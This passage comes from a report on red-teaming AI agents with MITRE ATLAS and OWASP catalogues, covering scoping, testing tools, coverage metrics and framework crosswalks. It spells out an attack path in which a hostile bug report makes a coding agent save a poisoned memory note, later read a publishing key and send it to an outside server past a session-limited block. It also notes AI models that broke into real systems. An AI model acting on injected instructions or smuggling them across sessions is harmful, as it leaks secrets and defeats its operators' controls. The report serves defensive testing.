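MITRE's report ends with the mitigation, so the company has to write the last two rows. As with the broker's mail service, the test checks whether the command is blocked, not the model's judgement, because the script always requests the command.

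OpenClaw's developers check security claims using mathematical models of their software. According to *Formal verification (security models)*, each claim has a check that a program can run, and many also have a deliberately faulty model, which shows that the check would catch a realistic bug. The models cover areas such as authorisation and access to tools but don't verify the full code, so a red team still has to attack the running product.

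This method does not work for the one-click attack. MITRE's table includes following a malicious link, modifying the agent's configuration and escaping to the host computer, but lists the mitigation for all three as "Still Under Investigation". A team that tested only techniques with a listed mitigation would have skipped a case in which the attacker gained control of the whole computer. The team could have written its own control, such as requiring a password to switch off the confirmation step. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a community-maintained draft, recommends checking the integrity of the configuration, but lists this as medium-term work.

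### Agreeing on the scope

The red team and the company next agree in writing on which techniques to try, starting from the system's design and what the attacker can reach. Here the attacker is a stranger without a login who can file bug reports and read the agent's public replies. The agent keeps notes between sessions, can make network requests, and has a configuration file that contains the key for publishing releases.

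| ATLAS technique | Maturity in MITRE's report | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Demonstrated | Test | Anyone can file a bug report |
| Memory poisoning | Demonstrated | Test | The agent keeps notes |
| Credentials from AI agent configuration | Demonstrated | Test | The file contains the publishing key |
| Exfiltration through an agent's tools | Realized | Test | The agent can make network requests |
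| Direct prompt injection | Demonstrated | Leave out | A stranger can't type to the agent, and the company has already tested its developers |
| Supply chain compromise through AI software | Realized | Leave out | The agent loads no third-party skills |

A technique's maturity is the last thing to consider. For example, attackers have used poisoned add-ons in real incidents, but an agent that loads no add-ons isn't exposed to them. Cunningham and Dotter report that users can now filter the ATLAS matrix by maturity, which helps when the list of techniques is long. The filter helps less with agents, because MITRE found that every technique in its OpenClaw investigation was either demonstrated or realized.

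The team should be wary of copying a vendor's exclusions. OpenClaw treats exposure to the public internet as out of scope for vulnerability reports, along with prompt injection that doesn't bypass a security boundary. That is reasonable for the software's maintainers, who can't stop users from putting a control panel online. But exposed control panels were the first case in MITRE's report, and one researcher found hundreds of them. A company that copied the exclusion wouldn't look for them.

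The scope also names the systems the team may touch. Someone has to check that the test copy is isolated from all other systems, because AI models under test in 2026 broke into real companies' systems.

### Joining techniques into a path

The company's one strong-looking control blocks network requests to outside addresses in any session where the agent has read text from the public. Testing the four chosen techniques separately might well show no problem. If a bug report tells the agent to send out the key, the block stops the request. Saving a note to memory isn't a violation, since that is part of the agent's job. In a session without text from the public, the agent can send requests, but nobody hostile is giving it instructions.

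The red team therefore writes the techniques as a path:

1. A stranger files a bug report with hidden instructions, and the agent reads it.
2. The agent saves a note that repeats the instructions.
3. The next day a developer asks for an unrelated fix. The agent loads the note and reads the publishing key from its configuration.
4. The agent sends the key to the stranger's server. The block is off because nobody has shown it a bug report in this session.
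5. The stranger uses the key to publish an altered release, without needing anyone to approve a merge.

The weakness appears when the techniques are combined, because the block lasts for one session and the notes last longer. MITRE found the same weakness in OpenClaw, which stored web pages, users' commands and the output of skills in one memory without recording how far to trust each item or setting an expiry date.

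The last step isn't specific to AI, so a tester would look it up in ATT&CK. In their review of automated red teaming, Srivastava and colleagues recommend using ATLAS for the steps that involve the model and ATT&CK for the stolen credentials, persistence and data theft around them. They also cite a Software Engineering Institute report which found that most red teaming of generative AI concentrates on jailbreaks and similar prompt attacks, with little threat modelling.

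End-to-end tests alone can miss an attack path that rarely works. Suppose step 1 works in 3% of attempts and steps 2 to 4 together work half the time. The key then leaks in 1.5% of attempts, and a team that makes 100 attempts has a 22% chance of seeing them all fail. The testers should also plant the note themselves and start from step 3. If about half of those attempts succeed, they know that only the agent's resistance to the bug report protects the key.

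Developers can use attack paths to decide what to fix first. In one of the three paths in OpenClaw's threat model, an attacker publishes a malicious skill, evades the registry's moderation, and harvests credentials. The registry scans skills for known patterns of abuse, so a sufficiently novel disguise can evade it. An installed skill runs with the agent's own privileges, without a sandbox. Adding a sandbox would limit the damage from malicious skills the scanner misses, and the project lists it as an immediate priority.

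### From a risk to a set of tests

For the parts of the path that depend on the model, the team needs many inputs. Srivastava and colleagues propose "risk-to-tests mappings", which give each OWASP category a set of starting prompts, ways to vary them, a criterion for a violation and a link to whoever has to fix the fault. For prompt injection through bug reports, the company's version might be:

| Part | Entry for LLM01:2026 |
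|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 20 realistic bug reports, each with an instruction to save a note about the publishing key |
| Variations | Reworded; in German; in Japanese; inside a pasted error log |
| Violation | The agent saves a note that contains the instruction |
| Link to repair | A violation opens a ticket for the team that maintains the agent's memory, and the bug report joins the regression tests |

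This gives 100 bug reports, including the originals. They are based on only 20 ideas, but the translations may reveal something that the rewording misses. Srivastava and colleagues point out that developers tune filters mainly on English, so an attack that fails in English may work in another language.

They recommend running the tests automatically whenever developers change the software, and keeping the prompt, the output, the judgement and a violation tag from each run. Some of their examples use category names from an early edition of the OWASP list, such as "Insecure Output Handling" and "Over-reliance", so a team that adopts the method should use the current names.

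A program can check whether a note contains the instruction. A team that uses a language model as the judge instead has to test the judge too. Srivastava and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the output's style raised one judge's rate of missed violations by up to 0.24. In extreme cases, deliberate manipulation caused a judge to miss every harmful output.

### What a tag means in each tool

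Several tools come with ready-made attacks and link them to OWASP or ATLAS. The links look alike in a report but mean different things.

| Tool | What the identifier belongs to | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| garak | A probe, which is a set of prompts for one kind of attack | The probe's author |
| promptfoo | A group of tests for one ATLAS tactic | The tool's developers |
| PyRIT | Nothing, unless the tester adds a label | The tester |
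| Dreadnode | A category of goal, such as leaking the system prompt | The tester picks the category, which comes with its links |

NVIDIA maintains garak, which has more than 190 probes. A tester can run every probe tagged "owasp:llm01" with one command. The tag sources listed in garak's documentation include the OWASP Top 10 and the EU AI Act but not ATLAS, so the red team would have to match probes to ATLAS techniques itself.

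The tag has no year, though. In a 2024 version, garak's configuration guide gives the example of a probe that uses pleading prompts to get Windows product keys from a model and is tagged "owasp:llm06". LLM06 was sensitive information disclosure at the time, became excessive agency in 2025, and is now unbounded consumption. Someone who read the result against the 2026 list would therefore think the model had a problem with costs.

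By default, garak sends each prompt five times and reports a failure if any response is a hit. A detector scores each response from 0 to 1, with a default cut-off for a hit of about 0.5. A company that keeps these defaults is therefore using a pass criterion it didn't choose. garak's *Writing a Probe* gives thirty prompts as a reasonable minimum for a new probe. By the broker's arithmetic, thirty prompts without a hit leave an upper bound of nearly 10% on the failure rate, and sending each prompt five times doesn't produce 150 independent trials.

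garak's *FAQ* says that the tool's results do not have scientific validity and that comparing scores from different probes is not meaningful. The tool is more useful for finding and recording failures. Its log contains the model's settings, every prompt and response, and the score for each, which is most of what belongs in the evidence field of a test record.

Promptfoo's documentation maps its tests to ATLAS tactics and lists AI Model Access as a gap with no direct checks. Some of its other mappings are loose. For example, the ATLAS tactic Resource Development covers what attackers prepare for themselves, such as tools and infrastructure. Promptfoo tests it by asking the model for help with cybercrime, illegal drugs and weapons. Passing shows that the model refuses such requests, but an attacker can still use another computer to prepare an attack.

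Microsoft's *Scenarios* lists ten ready-made campaigns for its PyRIT tool. The campaigns combine attack methods with sets of harmful goals, and none has an OWASP or ATLAS identifier. Most use no more than four goals from each set unless configured otherwise, so a run with the default settings is only a quick check. Many of the goals concern hateful or violent content, which matters little for an agent that fixes bugs. The red team would have to add its own goals, and could label them with the ATLAS techniques in its scope.

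Dreadnode's *Goal Categories* explains that the tester writes the goal and picks one of 15 categories for it. That category determines the links to OWASP, ATLAS and NIST, so two testers who run the same attack can report it under different entries if they pick different categories.

### MITRE's emulation playbooks

MITRE's scripts for prompt injection against chatbots are emulation playbooks, which are files that software can run to repeat an attacker's known steps. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the code uses Ansible, a common IT automation tool, and lets the tester choose the model.

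That choice is useful when a company is about to change models. It can run the same playbook against the old model and the new one, keep everything else the same, and attribute a large difference in results to the model. The playbook would be less useful for finding out what a determined attacker could do, because it repeats fixed steps and a determined attacker adapts. The first playbooks also cover only chatbots, so they wouldn't test the path through the agent's notes.

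As of May 2026, MITRE had not released the code but planned to publish it through the ATLAS project's GitHub pages and add it to Caldera, its tool for emulating attacks, through new plugins. In early 2023, MITRE released two Caldera plugins, Arsenal and Almanac, which added ATLAS techniques and profiles of adversaries who target AI systems. Until the new code is public, a red team has to write its own scripts for prompt injection or use one of the tools above.

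### Writing up a finding

If the attack path works, the red team can use one record to show the company's developers what to repair and its compliance officer which policy statement was untrue.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A public bug report led the agent to send a publishing key outside the company in a later session |
| Techniques (ATLAS 2026.05) | Indirect prompt injection; memory poisoning; credentials from AI agent configuration; exfiltration through an agent's tools |
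| Failed control | The software blocks outside requests in sessions that have read public text. It worked as written, but a note carried the text into a session without the block |
| Policy statement breached | "A person must approve every high-impact action that an AI agent takes." The company counts sending secrets outside as high-impact |
| Result | 2 of 100 attempts succeeded from the bug report; 11 of 20 with the note already in place; 0 of 20 with notes switched off |
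| Evidence | The bug reports and notes, logs of both sessions, version numbers, and the dummy key as it arrived at the testers' server |
| Repair | Label every note with its source, and apply the block to any session that loads a note from public text |
| Retest | Load a labelled note and check that the software refuses an outside request; load none and check that it allows one; then give a tester a day to get a note past the labelling |

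The entry on the failed control has to make clear whether the control malfunctioned or worked but wasn't enough. The company's existing test of the network block would still pass after this attack, so a developer who read only "network block failed" would look for a bug that isn't there. The attack stopped when the testers switched off notes, the one thing they had blamed, which supports their diagnosis.

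The retest does more than replay the attack, because a developer could make the original bug reports fail by filtering out a phrase they share, leaving the attack path open. It includes a day of free testing because the new control has an obvious weak point. If the agent rewrites a note, the software might label the new version as the agent's own.

### Following the list or leaving it

Practitioners disagree about how much of an engagement should follow a catalogue. One approach is to automate as much as possible. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025), a paper from the security training organisation SANS, proposes automated tests of an ATLAS mitigation against prompt injection while developers are still building the software. *AI security testing*, the OWASP AI Exchange's guidance on red teaming, also starts from a list of threats and gives testing strategies for several of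 the main ones. With a list, a new employee can repeat last year's tests, a company can run the same tests on two suppliers' systems, and it is clear what nobody tested.

Microsoft's red team placed more emphasis on human testers. In 2025, before ATLAS had most of its techniques for agents, the team published its lessons from testing 100 generative AI products. According to Srivastava and colleagues' summary, automation increases coverage, but human oversight remains indispensable, and red teaming is fundamentally different from benchmarking. A tester who notices that an agent keeps notes can investigate further, whereas a benchmark applies the same tests to every system.

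The OpenClaw investigation is good evidence for open-ended testing. A team following ATLAS in mid-January 2026 would have had no entries for the seven techniques that MITRE added in February. MITRE could add them because researchers had investigated without working from a list. But open-ended testing depends heavily on who does it, and five days without a finding may mean that the system is sound or that the tester was unlucky. Testers should therefore also log their failed attempts, so that others can judge how hard they tried.

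Srivastava and colleagues recommend relying mainly on automated tools and keeping human experts for the most complex or novel attacks. They don't say how many hours each should get, and the balance depends on whether a team counts attempts or working time, since tools can make thousands of attempts overnight. The software company could sensibly spend one of its ten days on the scope, two on setting up the automated tests and reading their results, five on open-ended attacks by people, and two on writing up findings and turning them into regression tests. Nearly all the attempts would then come from the list, even though people would spend half the working time exploring.

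If the team finds an attack in those five days that no ATLAS technique describes, it can propose a new technique. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has made it easier for outsiders to submit techniques, mitigations and case studies.

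## What mappings and coverage charts show

Each attempt so far has depended on someone deciding that an entry in one document corresponds to an entry in another. Kressel and colleagues made these matches for SAFE-AI, where some links to ATLAS are loose. Huang and colleagues decided which controls implement each ATLAS mitigation, and the software company decided which OWASP test suits its sentence on human approval. A table of such decisions is called a mapping, or crosswalk. In most mappings, two entries appear side by side and the reader has to guess how they relate.

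A row can mean at least four things.

| Meaning | Example | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | The AI Act's wording on data poisoning, and LLM05:2026 | Anyone working on one should probably read the other |
| Partly satisfies | A block on unapproved merges, and "A person must approve every high-impact action" | The company has dealt with merges, but not with payments or deletions |
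| Fully satisfies | A network that refuses all unencrypted connections, and "Agents must encrypt their messages to each other" | A company with the first has met the second |
| Tested by | The AISVS requirement on rotating credentials, and an attempt to use an old credential | The requirement has a test that can fail |

Reading a mapping that means "same subject" as "fully satisfies" is a serious mistake. A company that does so will believe it has met one requirement because it has met a different one on the same topic.

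If a mapping only shows that two entries share a subject, it holds in both directions, but if it shows that one entry satisfies the other, it usually holds in only one. For example, encrypting the agents' messages doesn't make the rest of the network refuse unencrypted connections. OWASP describes its crosswalk between the agentic Top 10 and AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, as "bidirectional". Readers can conveniently look things up from either end, but certification under AIUC-1 doesn't necessarily mean that a company has dealt with all ten risks.

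### The OWASP crosswalk

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU AI Act and standards from NIST and ISO. OWASP recommends using it to find which controls "address" a risk and to assess gaps in coverage. OWASP's description doesn't define "address", which could mean any of the first three things in the table above.

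In the introduction to an earlier version of *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, which covered 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks, Guilherme Junior states that every mapping file answers one question: "which controls from framework X address vulnerability Y?" But his descriptions of the files for the LLM Top 10 suggest that they answer several different questions.

| The LLM Top 10 mapped to | Contents of the file | Meaning it supports |
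|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques, with real incidents | Same subject |
| EU AI Act | Obligations by article, exposure to fines, a checklist | Same subject |
| OWASP's ASVS | Requirements for ordinary applications, at three levels | Partly satisfies |
| OWASP's AI Testing Guide | Test cases with pass criteria | Tested by |
| CWE and CVE, two public catalogues of software flaws | Root causes and confirmed vulnerabilities | None of the four, since the row identifies a cause |

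The meaning is clear only in the testing file, because a test case with a pass criterion can hardly be read any other way. None of the descriptions supports the meaning "fully satisfies", which a compliance officer is most likely to hope for.

The introduction also includes a chart of 20 frameworks against three OWASP lists, and all 60 cells contain a tick, which appears to mean that a mapping file exists. The chart has no row for the AI Testing Guide. That row would have an empty cell, because the project has files of test cases for the LLM and agentic lists but none for its list of 21 data security risks.

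The project does supply thresholds, which most catalogues lack. It includes LAAF, a tool that attacks an agent in six stages, and links each stage to OWASP entries. The threshold is 5% for the stage on injecting instructions, 10% for evasion, and 0% for the other four. Presumably these are the largest shares of attacks that may succeed. The table gives no number of trials, though, and 20 attempts without a success still leave an upper bound of about 14% on the true success rate. A threshold of 5% would also be far too high for the broker, which wanted to keep its own rate below 1%. A company could start from these figures but would have to justify them for its own system.

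In Guilherme Junior's web app, a company ticks the frameworks it has implemented, and the app uses the mappings to calculate a score and show the gaps. The app openly labels a score based only on ticks "unvalidated". The highest label, "Tool-Validated", requires evidence for at least 20 entries, so in the version with 41 entries, a company could earn it with no evidence for the other 21. The accepted evidence includes a "compliance report". If that means the reports that the project's script generates from the mappings, part of the validation is circular.

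### Rows that give a reason

A table from the research organisation RAND links security measures to entries in several OWASP lists and, unlike most crosswalks, gives a reason for each link. For example, it links automated anomaly detection to denial of service against a model because detection "helps identify and block unusual patterns in traffic". The word "helps" accurately implies that detection is only a partial defence.

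The reasons also let a reader catch an overstatement. RAND links the safe handling of secrets, such as API keys and certificates, to sensitive information disclosure and to model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. It does so because the measure "ensures" secure handling of sensitive data. But a company could store its keys perfectly and still run a chatbot that reveals customers' phone numbers. Without the column of reasons, a reader could not have seen that the link holds for keys but not for customer data.

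Some mapping rules guarantee that no gap will ever appear. In a sample project, AWS's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* tells developers to give each new risk exactly one OWASP identifier and the "closest" subcategory in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. There is always a closest subcategory, even when none fits. The limit of one OWASP identifier can also leave weaknesses unrecorded. The email assistant that forwarded the invoices was vulnerable to prompt injection and should never have been able to email strangers, but a developer who could record only prompt injection would have to leave out the second weakness.

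The sample project handles follow-up better than most mappings do. Besides a NIST subcategory, each risk needs a planned fix and a reference to a quality gate, which stays open until the fix is in place, so a developer who picks a poor subcategory still has to address the risk.

### How well the catalogues fit together

Some rows in the mappings are only loose matches because the catalogues only partly correspond. In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) coded 52 ATLAS case studies against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and found "substantial but uneven alignment" and three kinds of gap.

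Some OWASP categories rarely appear in the ATLAS case studies. Misinformation is a likely example, because ATLAS records what attackers do, and a chatbot can invent a court case without being attacked. A team that took all its tests from ATLAS case studies would probably miss such failures.

Other gaps involve vulnerabilities specific to one modality, or type of data, such as images or sound. For example, patterned glasses that fool a face recognition system don't fit naturally in a list about language models.

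The OWASP list also leaves out what attackers do to prepare. It describes weaknesses in the application under attack, but an attacker who trains a copy of the model to practise on does so on a separate computer. The company can't test what happens there. At most it can test whether it would notice the thousands of queries needed to make the copy. An accurate mapping would therefore leave some cells for preparation empty, and a mapping with no empty cells may contain false matches.

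Cisco, a network equipment company that also sells AI security products, gave a harsher assessment. Its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rated existing frameworks "Yes", "Partial" or "No" on seven dimensions. ATLAS got "No" on four: content safety, multi-agent systems and tools, multiple modalities, and unified integration. Cisco's own framework got "Yes" on all seven.

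The dimensions largely repeat the design principles of Cisco's framework, so the framework's perfect score is unsurprising. If MITRE drew up a chart with rows for documented incidents and links to mitigations, ATLAS would score very well. The "No" for content safety is accurate, since ATLAS catalogues attacks, not harmful text, but the gap is a fault only if someone expected ATLAS to cover both.

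The rating on agents and tools was hard to defend even in December 2025, since MITRE had added agent techniques that September. It added more in February 2026. In May, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), which is the part of MITRE that runs research with member companies, listed wider coverage of agents among the main results of its Secure AI project. Chang and colleagues probably have a better case on groups of agents that work together. Their framework has a separate objective for attacks that intercept, alter or impersonate communications, including messages between agents.

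The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, reached a milder conclusion in *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (March 2026). It said that the NIST, MITRE and OWASP frameworks provide foundations, but that significant gaps remain.

Comparing frameworks with each other can't reveal a risk that all of them omit. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, avoided this problem by starting from a list of six security goals for models that companies rent as a service. They then went through seven groups of frameworks and regulations clause by clause. None covered what they call service integrity from the customer's side, which they define as

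*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ *ε* and *c*(*S*, *x*) = *π*(*τ*(*x*)) for every request *x*.

Here *M*\* is the model the customer is paying for, and *S* is what the provider actually runs. *D* measures how far apart their outputs are, and *ε* is the difference the customer will tolerate. The second condition requires the charge *c* to match the published price *π* for the usage *τ*.

This matters for the insurance broker. Its test record requires the tested model version to match the live assistant's, but the broker has only the vendor's word that it does. If a reseller switches to a cheaper model in March, the 300 clean trials from February were run on a different model from the live one. A coverage chart with rows taken from those frameworks could still be entirely green on the day of the switch.

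### One technique, many variants

Security teams often display coverage as a heatmap, a copy of the catalogue's matrix with the covered techniques in green. The best work on what "covered" means is about ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for conventional networks, not ATLAS. It is also about detection, meaning whether a company's monitoring rules would raise an alarm.

*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) divides each technique into implementations, which are "behaviorally distinct" ways of carrying it out. For example, an intruder on a Windows computer can create a scheduled task that runs malicious code every night by using PowerShell, the command-line program schtasks.exe, an XML task definition, or direct edits to the Registry. Each route leaves different traces. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, the implementation coverage is 2/8, although a heatmap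 would still show the technique in green.

SpecterOps' *Why a Single Test Case is Insufficient* (2024) argues that if two tools do the same thing and a detection rule catches only one of them, the rule is recognising the tool and not the behaviour. A test with only that tool would pass, and the company wouldn't find out that the rule misses the other.

Feffer also grades the quality of each detection. A robust rule is hard for an attacker to evade, and a precise one seldom triggers on innocent activity. A rule that matches one filename may be precise, but an attacker can evade it by renaming the file. A rule that triggers on every new scheduled task is harder to evade, but it will also trigger whenever ordinary software schedules its updates, and staff will soon ignore it.

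MITRE has applied the method to Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the case study shows that high technique coverage can hide gaps in implementation coverage and in the quality of Windows detections. A second study, of 144 detection rules, also concluded that ATT&CK mappings alone don't show the depth or quality of coverage.

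The idea carries over to AI systems with one adjustment. A prompt injection can be worded in endless ways, so counting each wording as a variant would be impractical. Feffer's definition excludes incidental details and keeps differences in how the attack happens. For an agent that fixes bugs, an injected instruction in a bug report's title and one in an attached screenshot would be two variants, but rewording the title would not create a third.

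Suppose the software company has chosen ten ATLAS techniques for its agent. It lists 40 variants of them, using sub-techniques, case studies and its own system diagram.

| Technique | Known variants | Variants tested |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 9 | 2 |
| Direct prompt injection | 6 | 2 |
| Memory poisoning | 5 | 1 |
| Exfiltration through the agent's tools | 5 | 1 |
| Misuse of the agent's tools | 4 | 1 |
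| Credentials from the agent's configuration | 3 | 1 |
| Changes to the agent's configuration | 3 | 0 |
| Extraction of the system prompt | 2 | 2 |
| Cost harvesting | 2 | 1 |
| Supply chain compromise | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **40** | **12** |

The company can calculate three different coverage figures from the same tests. Nine of the ten techniques have at least one test, so it can report 90% coverage. It has tested 12 of 40 variants, which is 30%. Averaging the share of variants tested for each technique gives about 40%.

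The 90% figure also gives testers a bad incentive. If a manager rewards them for raising it, they will test a change to the agent's configuration, because that one test would bring the figure to 100%. Testing the other seven routes for indirect prompt injection would leave it at 90%, even though anyone who can file a bug report can try those routes.

A chart that colours a technique green because a test exists will also count tests the agent failed. If the agent failed on three of the 12 variants, the company has passing results for nine of 40, or 22.5%.

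Counting variants is also limited because the total includes only known ones. Feffer's team built its catalogue from ATT&CK's examples and a public library of small attack tests, using a language model to break the material into steps. A company that lists variants for ATLAS has less source material. If it covers 12 of 40 known variants and researchers publish ten more, its coverage will fall from 30% to 24% even though the agent hasn't changed. The company should therefore report the number covered, the total and the date along with the percentage.

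### When the numbers move

A correct mapping can become wrong when the catalogue it refers to changes. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP's 2026 edition kept all ten categories of the LLM list but moved eight of them.

| Number | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| LLM02 | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
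| LLM03 | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM04 | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| LLM05 | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM06 | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM07 | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

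Suppose a tester at the software company tagged a ticket "LLM06" in 2025 because the agent had permission to delete repositories. A new colleague looks up LLM06 in the current list and sees that it refers to unbounded consumption. The colleague checks that the agent has a spending cap and closes the ticket, even though the agent can still delete repositories.

Unversioned tags like garak's are common. For example, AWS's sample project lists a budget setting that slows or suspends an agent as the safeguard for LLM10. A reader using the 2026 list would take this to mean that a spending cap protects other software from unchecked output. RAND's table uses the same old numbering as garak's example, but it also names each risk, so readers can tell which one a number refers to.

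A script can convert 2025 tags to 2026 ones, since every old category has a successor. It must change them all at once, because replacing LLM03 with LLM04 and then LLM04 with LLM05 would turn every supply chain tag into a poisoning tag. A person also needs to review the system prompt leakage tags, because OWASP widened that category into hidden context exposure, which covers any background text that an attacker can read back. A test that tries only to extract the system prompt now covers only part of the category.

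Unlike OWASP, MITRE tends to keep an entry's number when it changes the name. For example, it renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" but kept the number AML.T0053. The number is therefore safer to record for ATLAS entries, while the name is safer for the OWASP list. A team that records the number, name and version doesn't have to remember this difference.

Changes in the law also make mappings outdated. The earlier version of the OWASP crosswalk directs readers who must comply with the EU AI Act "before August 2026" to a checklist for that date, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. That version also uses the 2025 numbers for the LLM list, so anyone moving to the September release should first check which edition of the list it follows.

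### One test for several audits

Companies still have a good reason to want mappings. Suppose the software company sells to hospitals and banks. One auditor assesses it against ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security. Another prepares a SOC 2 report, a common American audit of service companies. A bank asks about DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. All three want to know what happens if somebody steals an agent's credentials. The company has one test of credential rotation, and with a mapping it can send the same test record to all three. Without a mapping, its staff will have to answer the same question three times in different terms, which will probably leave them less time for testing.

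In its announcement, OWASP says the crosswalk should help organisations connect its guidance with the frameworks they already use. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP mapped the 2026 list to nine outside frameworks so that organisations could bring language models into existing risk programmes.

Using one list as a hub also saves work. Mapping 25 frameworks directly to one another would take 300 crosswalks, one for each pair. With the OWASP vulnerabilities as the hub, 25 sets of links connect every framework to every other through that list.

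Two mapping rows that each link entries on the same subject can, when chained, join entries that have little in common. For example, a control on least privilege might link to excessive agency, which might link to the AI Act's article on human oversight. Both links are reasonable, but a company can severely restrict an agent's permissions without anyone watching it, so least privilege doesn't provide human oversight.

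For finding the right file before an audit, "same subject" is enough. To spare the company a second audit, the row has to show how much of the requirement the evidence covers, and the auditor has to agree. For the sentence on human approval, the software company could write:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| From | AISVS, April 2026 draft, requirement 9.2.1 (human approval) |
| To | AI policy: "A person must approve every high-impact action that an AI agent takes" |
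| Relation | Partly satisfies |
| What remains | Installing packages; whether a developer may approve a change that the same developer requested |
| Tested by | 200 typed prompts, ten approved merges, and direct calls to the merge service |
| Last result | Pass or fail, with the date and the version of the agent |

A row like this takes perhaps ten minutes to write. The September crosswalk has 1,275 combinations of vulnerability and framework, many probably with several controls, so volunteers are unlikely to write such rows for all of them. A company needs to write them only for the combinations it intends to show an auditor.

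## Policy statements that the catalogues do not make testable

Mapping a policy statement to a catalogue can lead to a test only if the statement is testable. Some statements cannot be tested, however many techniques MITRE adds to ATLAS. There are four common causes, each illustrated here with a real clause.

| Cause | Clause, in short | Document |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | Development and deployment should stop when a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels" | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
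| It concerns people or institutions | Overseers must be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on a system's output | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
| A supplier holds the evidence | Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors | EU AI Act, Article 10 |
| The harm needs no attacker | A safe system doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |

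A clause can have more than one of these problems. For example, the AI Act doesn't define how aware an overseer has to be.

### An audit of three governance documents

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) audited NIST's framework and two other documents that companies use as security guidance: ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, and a risk toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Five researchers read each document line by line, looking for any recommendation that could weaken security if followed as written.

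The researchers found 136 concerns. Sixty came from missing instructions and 33 from ambiguous wording, together 68% of the total. Another 31 concerned weak protection of data, and they judged the other 12 unenforceable as written. Undefined phrases included "acceptable limits" and "exceeds risk tolerances" in the NIST material, and "easily accessible and easy to understand" in the ICO toolkit.

The researchers also rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4. Their best-known results are the percentages of risks that they classed as "unaddressed" by each document.

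| Document | Concerns | Published percentage | Percentage from the counts in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | 78 | 69.23% | 63% (49 of 78) |
| ALTAI | 28 | 75% | 61% (17 of 28) |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 80% | 63% (19 of 30) |

The paper's formula for these percentages counts a concern as "unaddressed" if the researchers rated its risk high or extremely high, whether or not anyone has dealt with it. The published percentages also don't match the paper's counts, which give nearly equal percentages for the three documents. A later passage gives yet another figure for NIST, 56.41%, and one table swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI. A revision in July 2025 kept the headline percentages.

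The scoring is also subjective. The researchers agreed closely on whether a passage raised a concern, with scores between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But those scores don't cover the ratings for probability and severity, which determine the percentages. Four industry experts each spent about an hour checking only some of the concerns. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge the subjectivity, and that ALTAI and the ICO toolkit were never meant to be security standards. Their finding that most concerns came from missing or vague instructions is more useful than the percentages, because readers can look up the phrases and judge for themselves.

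Some of the guidance has changed since the audit. NIST is revising its framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but those deletions won't add the missing thresholds. NIST also released a preliminary draft of its Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI on 16 December 2025, according to the National Law Review. In Europe, the AI Act has set legal requirements for several subjects, including human oversight, that ALTAI covers with voluntary questions.

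### Clauses without a threshold

Under NIST's framework, an organisation should stop developing and deploying a system with unacceptable risks until it can manage them "sufficiently". NIST defines neither "unacceptable" nor "sufficiently". As *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out, the framework is voluntary and doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk for any domain.

The best substitute is a value that the organisation sets itself, as it does for the credential rotation schedule in OWASP's standard or the "appropriate" security in Article 15 of the AI Act. The insurance broker could write a policy with two conditions that a tester can check: "We switch off the assistant's sending tool if the upper bound on its violation rate exceeds 1%, or if any customer's data reaches an outsider."

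The broker that chooses the limit also bears the consequences of failing the test, so someone outside the project should approve the limit before the test. Even an honestly chosen limit reflects the broker's view of what is acceptable, and the customers whose data is at risk might disagree.

Choosing a number can also settle a dispute over what a policy term means without anyone noticing. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that fairness has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. A lender that requires a ratio of at least 0.80 between outcomes for men and women has picked one of them. Its test can show whether the system meets that definition, but not whether the lender was right to choose it.

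### Clauses about people and institutions

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stop it and override its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check human oversight. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseers have had training on automation bias and that a stop button exists. This takes little effort, but an overseer who learned nothing from the training would still satisfy the first item. The second is to observe overseers at work and count how many bad outputs they catch. That takes time and expertise in psychology or user research, and results from one workplace may not apply to another.

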